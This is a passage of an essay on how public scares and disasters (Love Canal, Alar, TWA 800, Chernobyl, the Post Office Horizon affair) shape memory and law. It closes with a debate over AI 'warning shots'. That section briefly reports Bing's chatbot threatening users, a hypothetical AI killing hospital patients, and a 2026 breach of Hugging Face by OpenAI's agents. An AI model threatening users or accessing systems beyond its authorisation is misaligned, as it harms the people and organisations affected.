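Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, built a simple model of the informational part of these cascades. The model can be applied to residents judging a waste dump that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. They give their verdicts one at a time. Each resident has private evidence, such as a smell in the basement or a doctor's remark, that points to the truth 70% of the time. They also hear the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them. A resident who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

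Suppose the dump is in fact safe. The first resident follows their own evidence. The second does the same if it agrees with the first verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second resident tosses a coin. After two verdicts there are three possible results:

- Both say "safe": 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5%
- Both say "dangerous": 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5%
- They disagree: 21%

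Now suppose that the first two residents have both said "dangerous", but the third resident's own evidence points to "safe". If the dump were dangerous, the first two would both say so 59.5% of the time and the third would get misleading evidence 30% of the time, so both would happen 17.9% of the time. If the dump were safe, the corresponding figures would be 19.5% and 70%, which give 13.7%. The chance that the dump is dangerous is therefore about 57%, so a sensible third resident says "dangerous" despite their own evidence.

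The fourth resident learns nothing from that verdict, because the third would have given it whatever their own evidence showed. So the fourth is in the same position as the third and also says "dangerous", as does everyone afterwards. If the first two residents disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Almost every group eventually ends up in a cascade, and the share that settles on the wrong answer is 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%.

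A resident who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so hearing the others' verdicts helps little. If 25 residents compared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The group fails because people share their conclusions but not their evidence, even though nobody in the model is foolish or dishonest.

The model also predicts that cascades break easily. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that people in a cascade know how little evidence it rests on. A single public test, even one no more reliable than one resident's evidence, can be enough to make the next person use their own evidence again. In laboratory versions of the game, some players also rely on their own evidence when the model predicts they will follow the others, and long unbroken cascades are rare. If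 informational cascades alone explained public scares, a scare should collapse soon after the first reassuring report. The fear at Love Canal did not, so Kuran and Sunstein's explanation depends heavily on reputation and on distrust of official reassurance.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were built there. In 1976, after several years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and stories spread of burned children, foul smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in nearby basements. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, the EPA did not consider these levels threatening.

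Lois Gibbs, a local resident, read about the site in June 1978 and took a petition door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association, and Kuran and Sunstein use her as their main example of an availability entrepreneur. She urged neighbours to report any change in their health, even a few extra pimples, and the campaigners decided to take an adult's and a child's coffin to the state capitol as "a way of keeping us in the news". In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily, which alarmed everyone who had to stay. The governor, who was fighting a close election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

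A second wave of alarm came in 1980, when a study for the Justice Department reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA's reviewers had checked it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel set up by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had little effect. After residents held two EPA officials hostage, President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

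Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had proved that the site posed a significant risk to anyone, and that the money could have saved many more lives elsewhere. Later health research supports part of this. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) followed 5,052 people and found 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, which was 0.95 times the number expected from rates in New York State outside New York City. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) found no difference in overall death rates. The chromosome study was weak because it relied on a small number of volunteers, had no comparison group and did not conceal the source of the samples from the laboratory. A better-designed study found no excess of abnormalities.

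But the cancer research also counts against calling the scare false. Gensburg and colleagues describe Love Canal as one of the most seriously contaminated waste sites in the United States, with at least 200 different chemicals, and report that tests found many of the volatile ones in the air of adjacent homes. Former residents had 1.44 times as many bladder cancers as expected and 1.48 times as many kidney cancers. Either excess could be due to chance, though other studies have linked these cancers to similar chemicals. The study left out cancers diagnosed before 1979, and half of the people in it were 30 or younger at the start, so many cancers may have developed after the study ended.

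The families had also moved away, so cancer rates afterward can't show what would have happened if everyone had stayed. The evidence therefore supports Kuran and Sunstein's claim that reports of mass illness went beyond the facts, but not their suggestion that the contamination was in doubt.

The effect on the law is less clear than the effect on public opinion. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the EPA was already drafting a law on waste sites before the 1978 publicity, though they think the publicity was crucial to its passage. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, notes that similar cases elsewhere in the country also led to the congressional hearings behind Superfund. Love Canal may have opened a policy window, a short period in which a blocked law can pass, without shaping much of the law's content.

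### Alar

Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer and make them look better. Alar breaks down into UDMH, a chemical that causes cancer in animals. In January 1989, interim results from a study by the manufacturer, Uniroyal, showed more tumours in rodents that had received high doses of UDMH, but no increase in those that had received moderate amounts of Alar. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated from these results that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children.

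The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a red apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for consumers to hear the message from many outlets within a short time, so that the story would "achieve a life of its own". Shops and school canteens removed apples, and Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but demand for apples had already collapsed. Before the end of the year, Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States, apparently to avoid the cost of fighting the EPA over its approval. The EPA said it would seek changes to the law to make suspected carcinogens easier to ban.

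The NRDC's estimate was about 26 times the EPA's first figure and 60 times its later one, which was one in 250,000. This is good evidence of exaggeration, but even the EPA's later figure implies some cancers. The NRDC's numbers imply a population of 20 to 26 million preschool children, so a risk of one in 250,000 would mean roughly 80 to 100 cancers. Kuran and Sunstein also cite a United Nations panel that found that Alar does not cause cancer in mice and is not dangerous to people. As they report it, the mouse finding concerns Alar itself, whereas the worrying results concerned UDMH. In a footnote, they mention David Rall and Philip Landrigan's opposing view that the case against Alar rested on solid science.

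Apple growers sued the NRDC and the makers of *60 Minutes*. The courts ruled for the broadcaster because the growers could not prove its statements false, but they did not find that the statements were true. The evidence shows that the campaign overstated a small and uncertain risk, but not that taking the chemical off the market was a mistake, since the chemical's benefit to consumers was mostly better-looking apples. Kuran and Sunstein accept that replacing the chemical may have turned out well, and object mainly to the panic that led to it.

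### TWA Flight 800

The crash of TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 killed all 230 people aboard, and rumours of a bomb or a missile spread quickly. Within 45 days of its creation, a White House commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism, and within another month President Clinton had signed most of them into law. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that the safeguards' direct costs to taxpayers were $400 million a year, and that the total was more than $6 billion including costs to consumers and producers.

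When they wrote, investigators had recovered about 95% of the wreckage and found no evidence of a bomb or missile, but did not yet know the cause. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in one of the aircraft's tanks, most likely because of an electrical fault. The remedy in this case was the most clearly mismatched of the three, because the security measures could not have prevented the crash that prompted them. However, the politicians acted on rumour before anyone had established the facts, so memory had little influence on their response.

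A measure adopted in response to the wrong cause may still be useful, since terrorists had destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 and would hijack four in September 2001. Kuran and Sunstein argue, however, that costlier and slower flights push some travellers onto the roads, where they are more likely to die. That is plausible, but they give no count of the lives lost or saved. They also believe that officials privately doubted the terrorism theory and took it seriously in public only because denial would have looked callous. They cite only unspecified "indications" of this, so the reputational half of the cascade is weakly documented here.

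### The false scare as a remembered story

People who cite Love Canal or Alar as examples of hysteria also oversimplify, claiming that activists frightened the public about nothing. This account leaves out the chemicals in Love Canal basements and the rodent tumours in Alar studies, and it could lead a lawmaker to dismiss the next warning too quickly. Kuran and Sunstein mostly avoid this oversimplification, but they also make slips. For example, they write that substitutes for Alar might be "equally effective against pests", although growers did not use Alar to kill pests.

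They also admit, in another footnote, that their vivid opening examples exploit the reader's availability heuristic, but they argue that the theory doesn't depend on any one example. That is fair to a point, but they chose the three cases for how well they illustrate the theory, so the cases can't show how often cascades mislead the public or draw attention to a danger that officials have neglected.

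### What a cascade leaves behind

A cascade usually spreads a belief about a present danger within weeks or months, though at Love Canal it took about two years. Kuran and Sunstein explain how that belief can become a collective memory, which can last for decades. The cascade stops when nobody has anything to gain by changing what they say in public. By then a law or a government programme may be in place. Anyone who comes to doubt the story knows that speaking up will be unpopular and probably won't change other people's minds. Children then grow up hearing the version their elders no longer dispute.

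The documentaries, hearings and statute also kept Love Canal in public memory, and campaigners kept the name in use by warning of new Love Canals. In 1987 the EPA found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, ahead of pesticides, water pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. In 1998 a publisher reissued Gibbs's book about the site.

The ranking shows that people were still worried, but a survey that found them repeating the errors of 1978–1980 twenty years later would be much stronger evidence that the cascade had distorted public memory. Kuran and Sunstein say that many people too young to remember the news coverage know Love Canal as a story of greedy industrialists and poisoned families, but they don't report any survey evidence for this.

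### When the odds stop mattering

The availability heuristic leads people to misjudge how likely a danger is. Sunstein argues that strong emotion can cause a different error, probability neglect, in which people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and pay too little attention to its likelihood, even when they know the odds. Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later used the idea to explain why governments overreact to fearsome risks.

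Sunstein draws on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a painful but not dangerous electric shock. For the loss of money, the median answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, it was already $7 at 1% and rose only to $10 at 99%, so the probability had much less effect on what people would pay.

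These were imaginary choices with small stakes, so they don't show that a legislature would make the same mistake. Sunstein also says that large differences in probability often do affect behaviour, and that people pay more attention to the odds when they can see what they would have to give up for a precaution. He cites an unpublished study by Matthew Harrington, in which frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster.

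Probability neglect also requires a probability that people could have known. Sunstein accepts that focusing on the worst case may be reasonable when nobody can estimate the odds. Love Canal residents arguably faced that situation in the summer of 1978, because scientists had only begun to test their homes. Apple buyers in 1989 are a better example of probability neglect, since the EPA soon published an estimate. Someone who pictures a child with cancer may find one chance in 111,000 hardly more comforting than one in 4,200, which would make it hard to calm a scare with better estimates.

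### Safeguards and the case for public fear

Kuran and Sunstein want lawmakers to be able to resist a cascade without ignoring the public, which is difficult because public fear can reflect reasonable values as well as mistakes. People object more strongly to a danger that others impose on them, that they can't control, or that threatens children, and a count of expected deaths leaves all of this out. Kuran and Sunstein agree that such judgements should influence policy, as long as people understand the facts. Whether their reforms would respect that principle depends on the details.

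Kuran and Sunstein propose a committee in Congress that would compare many kinds of risk and have power over both legislation and spending. It might have limited Superfund by pointing out that poor diet causes far more cancers than abandoned waste. But people have some choice about what they eat, and the families at Love Canal had not chosen to live beside chemical waste. A committee that ranked risks by deaths alone would miss this difference. A committee that also considered consent or fairness would have to decide how much extra weight to give them, which is a political question. The committee would also slow Congress down, which could help an industry that prefers no law.

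Peer review, in which independent experts check the evidence behind a regulation, is easier to reconcile with public values because it deals mainly with facts. Before the chromosome study reached the front page, reviewers could have pointed out that it had no comparison group. But how much proof a government needs before it moves families with small children was not theirs to decide, because that depends on how one weighs a needless evacuation against a late one. Kuran and Sunstein admit that scientists have biases too, and may hesitate to question a popular claim under their own names. They suggest letting reviewers stay anonymous, though this could make a suspicious public trust them less.

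Cost-benefit analysis would require agencies to state a rule's likely benefits and costs. It can reveal harms that a vivid story hides. For example, an analysis of a proposal to require safety seats for young children on aircraft found that the extra expense would increase deaths by leading more families to drive. Cost-benefit analysis can also support strict rules, as it did for removing lead from petrol. Kuran and Sunstein would strengthen the White House office that reviews regulations and have courts reject rules that plainly do more harm than good.

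The democratic objection to cost-benefit analysis is that a total may not show who pays and who benefits. A rule may fail the test because it protects a few hundred people at great expense, even if someone else's negligence put them in danger. Kuran and Sunstein don't want the analysis to settle every decision, but that answers the objection only if officials openly explain when and why they depart from its result.

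Kuran and Sunstein's least coercive proposal is a public website called the Risk Information Site. It would give the latest estimates for many dangers, with a simple summary for beginners and more technical layers below, and would present both sides where scientists disagreed. Like today's AI incident databases, it would depend on people trusting whoever ran it, and they would prefer an organisation outside government. The site would also publish anonymous polls beside polls that required respondents' names, so readers could see whether others were hiding their doubts.

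Such a site could respect public values by listing who bears each risk and whether they agreed to it, as well as the likely number of deaths. But accurate figures may not calm people who are already frightened. When the health department gave Love Canal's residents its test results without explaining them, one mother looked at the sheet of numbers, burst into tears and asked if she was going to die. In the experiment on nuclear energy described earlier, people who read balanced articles passed on fewer errors, but their messages remained negative.

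Product defamation laws carry the greatest risk of silencing reasonable fears. By 1999 twelve American states had passed laws that let producers sue people who spread falsehoods about their products, mostly perishable foods. Kuran and Sunstein think such laws could discourage deliberate scares and are at least as likely to do good as harm, but their own examples suggest otherwise. Texas beef producers sued the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey and lost, apparently because they could not show that she had knowingly said anything false. A law limited to deliberate lies would not cover most cascades, which spread through people who believe what they are saying. It could still deter people from giving honest but uncertain warnings, because even a successful defence costs money. The laws also punish only false alarms, so producers could not use them to sue a company that falsely told the public its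 product was safe.

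## When a disaster leads to a law and when it does not

Congress passed new laws after Love Canal and after the crash of TWA Flight 800, but public fear often leads to no law. Several large tanker spills hit American waters in the 1970s, yet attempts to create a federal oil spill policy failed. It is hard to blame distorted memory for a law without knowing what else it needed to pass.

### What an event can do

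The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and in 1984 described policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to address. The solution stream contains proposals that officials, academics and lobbyists have drafted, often years earlier. The politics stream consists of the public mood, election results and the balance of organised interests. A policy window opens when someone can join all three streams, and it usually closes soon.

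Kingdon's theory predicts that a disaster alone will change little. A disaster can push a problem to the top of the agenda, but if nobody has a workable proposal, or the governing party opposes the one on offer, the opportunity passes and the law stays the same.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for anything that suddenly drew attention to a problem, such as a disaster, a symbol that caught on or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues for limiting the term to events with a definite time and place. Under this definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. Companies and officials therefore have no time to prepare their version before the news is public.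 Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until it has happened.

In earlier work, Birkland expected a focusing event to make people examine its causes and learn from them, which would narrow the debate to a few plausible remedies. On that view, a disaster should lead to laws that better reflect the documented facts. Birkland now thinks this was at best incomplete. Large events turn into symbols, and each side interprets them to suit its existing aims.

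The attacks of 11 September 2001 are one of Birkland's examples. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but people in aviation security also used the attacks to promote many older ideas, such as better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport staff. The USA Patriot Act, which passed within weeks, combined criminal justice measures that many on the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was not set up until more than a year later.

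Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and underfunded school programmes. The laws that followed mostly provided harsher penalties and money for school security. Congress has little power over public schools and can't easily restrict films or music, so it legislated where it could. In both cases, the event influenced when lawmakers acted, while old proposals and constitutional limits strongly influenced what they enacted.

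### Counting disasters and reforms

The 85-country comparison by Nohrstedt and colleagues is the broadest test of whether disasters drive reform, and it found no sign that they do. It used governments' own ratings of their progress under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement that covers matters such as early warning, public education and emergency preparedness.

The researchers measured disasters against each country's own history, because the theory concerns events bad enough to shock people. Canada, for instance, lost 15 people to floods and storms in 2007–2011, less than half its usual rate, while Australia lost 21, almost three times its usual rate. Neither country's policies changed noticeably. The result held whether the researchers compared the period with the previous ten, twenty, thirty or forty years.

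Reform was common, with 63 of the 85 countries reporting some improvement, but it didn't depend on how badly disasters had hit a country. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered economic losses several times their long-run average. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan, whose losses included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, reported none.

The Japanese result also shows that the scores can miss major reforms. After the tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan abolished its nuclear regulator and set up a new one in 2012, but that change hardly bears on a questionnaire about preparing for floods and earthquakes. The method also cannot detect reform in countries where the disaster did not happen. Germany suffered no damage from the accident, yet its parliament voted within four months to close all the country's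 reactors by 2022.

Self-grading may also hide some reform. Officials who have just seen their warning system fail may grade it more harshly than before, even while they are improving it. Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that governments gained nothing by inflating their scores, but officials could still have honestly changed their standards. The study is good evidence against the idea that disasters regularly improve disaster policy, but weaker evidence about technology.

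*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Deaths had few effects on what cities did, and older disasters had none. Economic losses prompted measures against the kind of disaster that had caused them, but only in countries with stable politics or a civil service that appoints people on merit.

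Of all the measures, 47% dealt with a kind of disaster that had recently struck the region and 17% with a kind that hadn't. Cities that had suffered more disasters also took fewer measures against unfamiliar kinds. Cities seem to have been preparing for the last disaster, though one that floods often has good reason to expect another flood. An industrial accident is a poorer guide to the next one, because engineers change the technology in the meantime.

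### Laws that were waiting for a disaster

Averages across countries don't show what happened in the cases where a law followed. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examine one of the most famous cases, the American drug law of 1938, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They start from what they call the tragedy narrative, in which public outrage over a dramatic event drives politicians to regulate.

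In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used safely as a tablet or powder against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. It sent out 633 shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide. The elixir killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995).

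The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no federal law. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they and other officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

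All three of Kingdon's streams were present in this case. A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been in Congress for five years, and its supporters had settled most of the disagreements over it before it stalled. The deaths made the problem urgent. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, then offered a causal story, which is an account of what caused a problem and who is to blame, and so implies a remedy. Massengill's owner denied responsibility and said the company had made no error in manufacturing the product. Campbell blamed the "inadequate" law and said that only a new one could prevent more deaths. Congress passed the new law in June 1938.

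The deaths also led Congress to add a section to the law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Ballentine writes that even a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison, so the added rule directly addressed the documented cause.

Carpenter doubts that the tragedy did this by itself. According to a review of his book *Reputation and Power* in the magazine Asterisk, he argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped the story to their advantage. By this account, the press had given the poisonings little coverage and largely ignored the victims, who were mostly African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a report, written with help from the Department of Agriculture, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Carpenter makes a similar argument about the 1962 drug law, which followed the thalidomide disaster in Europe.

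Ballentine's article, published in the FDA's own magazine, also focuses on children with sore throats and on inspectors' persistence. By the usual count, 34 of the 105 dead were children. The story that moved Congress therefore seems to have been selective about who died, but it was accurate about what killed them and why nobody had stopped it. That selectiveness doesn't amount to distortion, because a full list of victims would have supported the same remedy. The deaths also still play a large role in Carpenter's argument, since the FDA had wanted more power for years and got the law only once it had a disaster to cite.

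Oil spills allow a closer comparison, because similar accidents had different results. After the *Argo Merchant* broke up off Massachusetts in 1976, Congress failed to pass a general law on spills. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised penalties and required spill drills, emergency plans and double hulls for tankers. Matejova (2023) attributes much of the difference to the location in *Silver Linings*. Americans saw Alaska as their last unspoiled frontier, and the press had pictures of oiled birds and a story about a drunk captain.

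Matejova argues that such spills can send the law in a new direction, not just speed up changes already under way. In this case, though, the failed bills of earlier years suggest that the direction was already fairly well set. Her cases also can't show how often spills change the law, because she picked three of the most influential spills in recent history. They do suggest that an accident's setting can matter as much as its size, which is troubling if one wants laws to reflect how serious a risk is.

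### Chernobyl and Fukushima

When reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The other sets out how countries can ask for and give help.

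Five months is very fast for a treaty. The treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its sponsors had designed a fast process for it. After Chernobyl, governments could work through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers on its staff and the Soviet Union as a member. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on sharing information about accidents in 1985, which gave the drafters something to build on.

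The Chernobyl conventions dealt with the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries, not with the explosion itself. Governments could agree that neighbours deserved a warning even though no one had yet settled why the reactor blew up. Other countries had experienced the Soviet silence themselves, so a false story about it was unlikely to take hold. A treaty on reactor design would have depended much more on getting the technical cause right.

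The accident at Fukushima in 2011 received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. This time the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan. In 2015 they considered a Swiss proposal to strengthen the convention on nuclear safety by amending it, but too few governments agreed, and they settled for a declaration that was also non-binding.

Fukushima and Chernobyl aren't fully comparable. Winds carried most of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific, so other countries suffered less, and the conventions of 1986 had already filled the most obvious gap in international law. Still, the severity of an accident doesn't determine the legal response. Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, produced no treaty.

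### The Post Office Horizon affair

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. The software, which Fujitsu supplied, sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office held its sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, responsible for these shortfalls. Many paid with their own savings. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting.

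Information about the cause was publicly available long before Parliament acted. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published sub-postmasters' accounts of the problem in 2009, and forensic accountants hired by the Post Office raised concerns in 2013. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment. By the start of 2024 a public inquiry was also hearing evidence, yet the courts had overturned fewer than a hundred convictions.

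Over four evenings in early January 2024, ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the sub-postmaster who led the campaign for justice. Within a week of the last episode, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to clear the victims. On 24 May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the convictions as a group in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland soon passed its own version.

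This case challenges the claim that remembered stories make worse laws, because a simplified story brought lawmakers closer to the record. The drama compressed about two decades into four episodes, followed a few of the hundreds of victims and gave viewers a modest hero and an arrogant institution. It had the narrative form that Schudson warned about, but it correctly showed that faulty software had produced the shortfalls and that the Post Office had gone on blaming people while denying that anything was wrong. The judge had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier, in a judgment that few voters will read.

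The drama also benefited from its timing. It arrived when a solution was available and politicians had a strong reason to please the public, as Kingdon's theory would predict. In December 2023 the government's advisory board on compensation had urged ministers to overturn the convictions as a group, and a bill to extend the compensation scheme was already before Parliament. A general election was due within about a year.

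The Post Office Horizon scandal fits Birkland's stricter definition of a focusing event poorly. The harm happened slowly, in one branch after another, so the public and ministers never discovered it together on a single day. In January 2024, a symbol caught on, which Kingdon counted as a focusing event but Birkland prefers not to. The narrower definition may be useful for studying accidents, but it leaves out one of the clearest recent examples of a story producing a law.

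The Act cleared people without examining each case, so Parliament accepted that it might clear a few who were guilty, and some lawyers disliked seeing politicians overrule the courts. The Act also kept the presumption in English criminal law that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't, which had made it harder for defendants to challenge Horizon. The drama had made viewers care about the victims, and the Act helped them. The law of evidence is much harder to dramatise on television, but preventing another such scandal would have required changing it.

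The story may have been so accurate because it came late enough for its writers to draw on a court judgment, years of journalism and evidence from the inquiry. After the crash of TWA Flight 800, by contrast, politicians acted on a rumour while investigators were still recovering the wreckage. One case can't establish that a thorough record leads to a truer story, but it shows that a record that seems to have had little effect on lawmakers can still provide the material for a story that eventually leads them to act.

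### The debate over AI warning shots

People who worry about extreme risks from AI often expect a warning shot, a harmful incident short of catastrophe that will make those risks credible. They reason that a disaster no one has seen sounds like science fiction to many voters and legislators. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has said he hoped for such an event, provided that AI was undeniably its cause.

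Used broadly, the term also covers events in which nobody is hurt, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot showed the public what AI could do and reached 100 million users in about two months. Governments set up AI safety institutes, and European legislators amended the draft AI Act. But the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced only a non-binding declaration.

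Sceptics reply that people can interpret the same event differently. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation. Someone already worried about AI sees a dangerous system that happens to be weak, while someone else sees a funny bug that engineers can fix. A near miss is especially easy to dismiss, because people can treat the absence of harm as proof that the danger was small.

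Some campaigners for a pause in AI development make a related point by imagining a disaster in which an AI system that runs intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The early false explanations resemble the rumours after TWA Flight 800. The campaigners conclude that the public will recognise such an incident only if it already understands the risk.

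A warning may also push governments in the opposite direction from the one campaigners want. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 frightened many Americans and led to a race with the Soviet Union. Within a year Congress had passed a large education spending programme, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An AI incident involving a foreign rival could similarly persuade legislators to speed up development at home.

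Researchers who have looked at earlier crises for guidance suggest that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

- Existing institutions: a trusted body already has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- Clear attribution: nobody can seriously dispute what caused the harm.
- Cross-border harm: several countries suffer directly.
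- Aligned politics: the main governments and industries see something to gain from an agreement.
- Ready solutions: someone has already worked out a practical remedy.

Chernobyl met all five reasonably well. So did the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole, which came eleven years after scientists first warned about the chemicals responsible. By then the United Nations had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

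COVID-19 met fewer of the conditions. It harmed every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disputed the origin of the virus, and relations between the United States and China were poor. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a massive focusing event that arrived amid misinformation and political polarisation. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States, and it has no direct enforcement powers.

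The conditions are sensible, but they overlap and come from a handful of well-known crises, too few to show which conditions are essential. A crisis isn't always necessary, since countries agreed to treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any major disaster there. The conditions concern agreements between countries, and a national legislature can act when fewer of them are met. For example, nobody abroad had to suffer harm or agree for the Horizon law to pass.

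Judged by this list, AI is poorly placed for a treaty. It has no international body with the IAEA's combination of expertise and standing, and the largest AI powers are rivals. Attribution may be the hardest condition to meet, because an accident could result from the model, the company that deployed it, an attacker or all three. False stories are also most likely to take hold when the cause is this uncertain. After Chernobyl, radiation measurements in Sweden made the accident hard for Moscow to deny, but the evidence of what caused an AI incident may be in logs that only one company holds. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has given both sides of the debate a real incident to argue over. The bills that followed show that such an incident can get legislators' attention, but introducing a bill is still far from passing a law.

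## How the remembered cause selects the legal remedy

A law passed after an incident has to change somebody's behavior, and its supporters choose whose according to what they think went wrong. The political scientist Deborah Stone argues in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, first published in 1989) that people fight over causal stories because the winning story determines who takes the blame, who pays and who gets the power to fix the problem.

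*Developing Causal Stories*, a Maricopa Community Colleges text for students, sets out Stone's four categories of cause: accidental, intentional, inadvertent and mechanical. In an accidental story, such as one about a flood, nobody is at fault, so the government offers relief. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused the harm, which calls for punishment or a ban. In an inadvertent story, someone acted on purpose but failed to foresee or prevent the result, which is close to what lawyers call negligence. The usual remedies are safety standards, warnings, inspections and compensation. In a mechanical story, a machine or an obedient employee carries out somebody else's will, and attention moves to whoever designed the machine or gave the order.

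Stone also discusses complex causes, where the harm comes from interactions among many parts of a system. The matching remedy is to redesign the system. Such explanations often fit technology incidents best, but they do badly in politics because they identify no single culprit and no obvious place to intervene. If Stone is right, people who retell a complex incident will tend to blame negligence or intent.

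### How countries settle on a cause

On the night of 3 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and released a gas that killed up to 3,500 people almost at once. Sheila Jasanoff's *Restoring reason* describes different accounts of the cause. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a disgruntled employee, which would have cleared the company. Many victims blamed the company and wanted its chief executive in prison. Other critics blamed a world economy that let multinationals endanger the poor.

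In 1989 India's Supreme Court brokered a $470 million settlement that didn't require anyone to accept any of these accounts. When Jasanoff visited Bhopal in 2004, the victims, the government and the company still disagreed about what had happened.

Britain reached much more agreement about BSE, or "mad cow disease", which had probably spread through cattle feed containing ground meat and bone. The agriculture ministry had reassured the public that people were unlikely to catch it, but in 1996 the government announced ten deaths from a human form. A public inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Phillips, criticised the ministry's secrecy and errors of judgement, but warned readers not to expect "villains or scapegoats". The government abolished the ministry and created a Food Standards Agency, which addressed institutional failure rather than individual wrongdoing.

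The 9/11 Commission blamed intelligence agencies for failing to share what they knew, and recommended a single director to coordinate them. Judge Richard Posner objected that this recommendation did not follow from the commission's analysis. He preferred narrower measures, such as secure cockpit doors and better evacuation plans for buildings.

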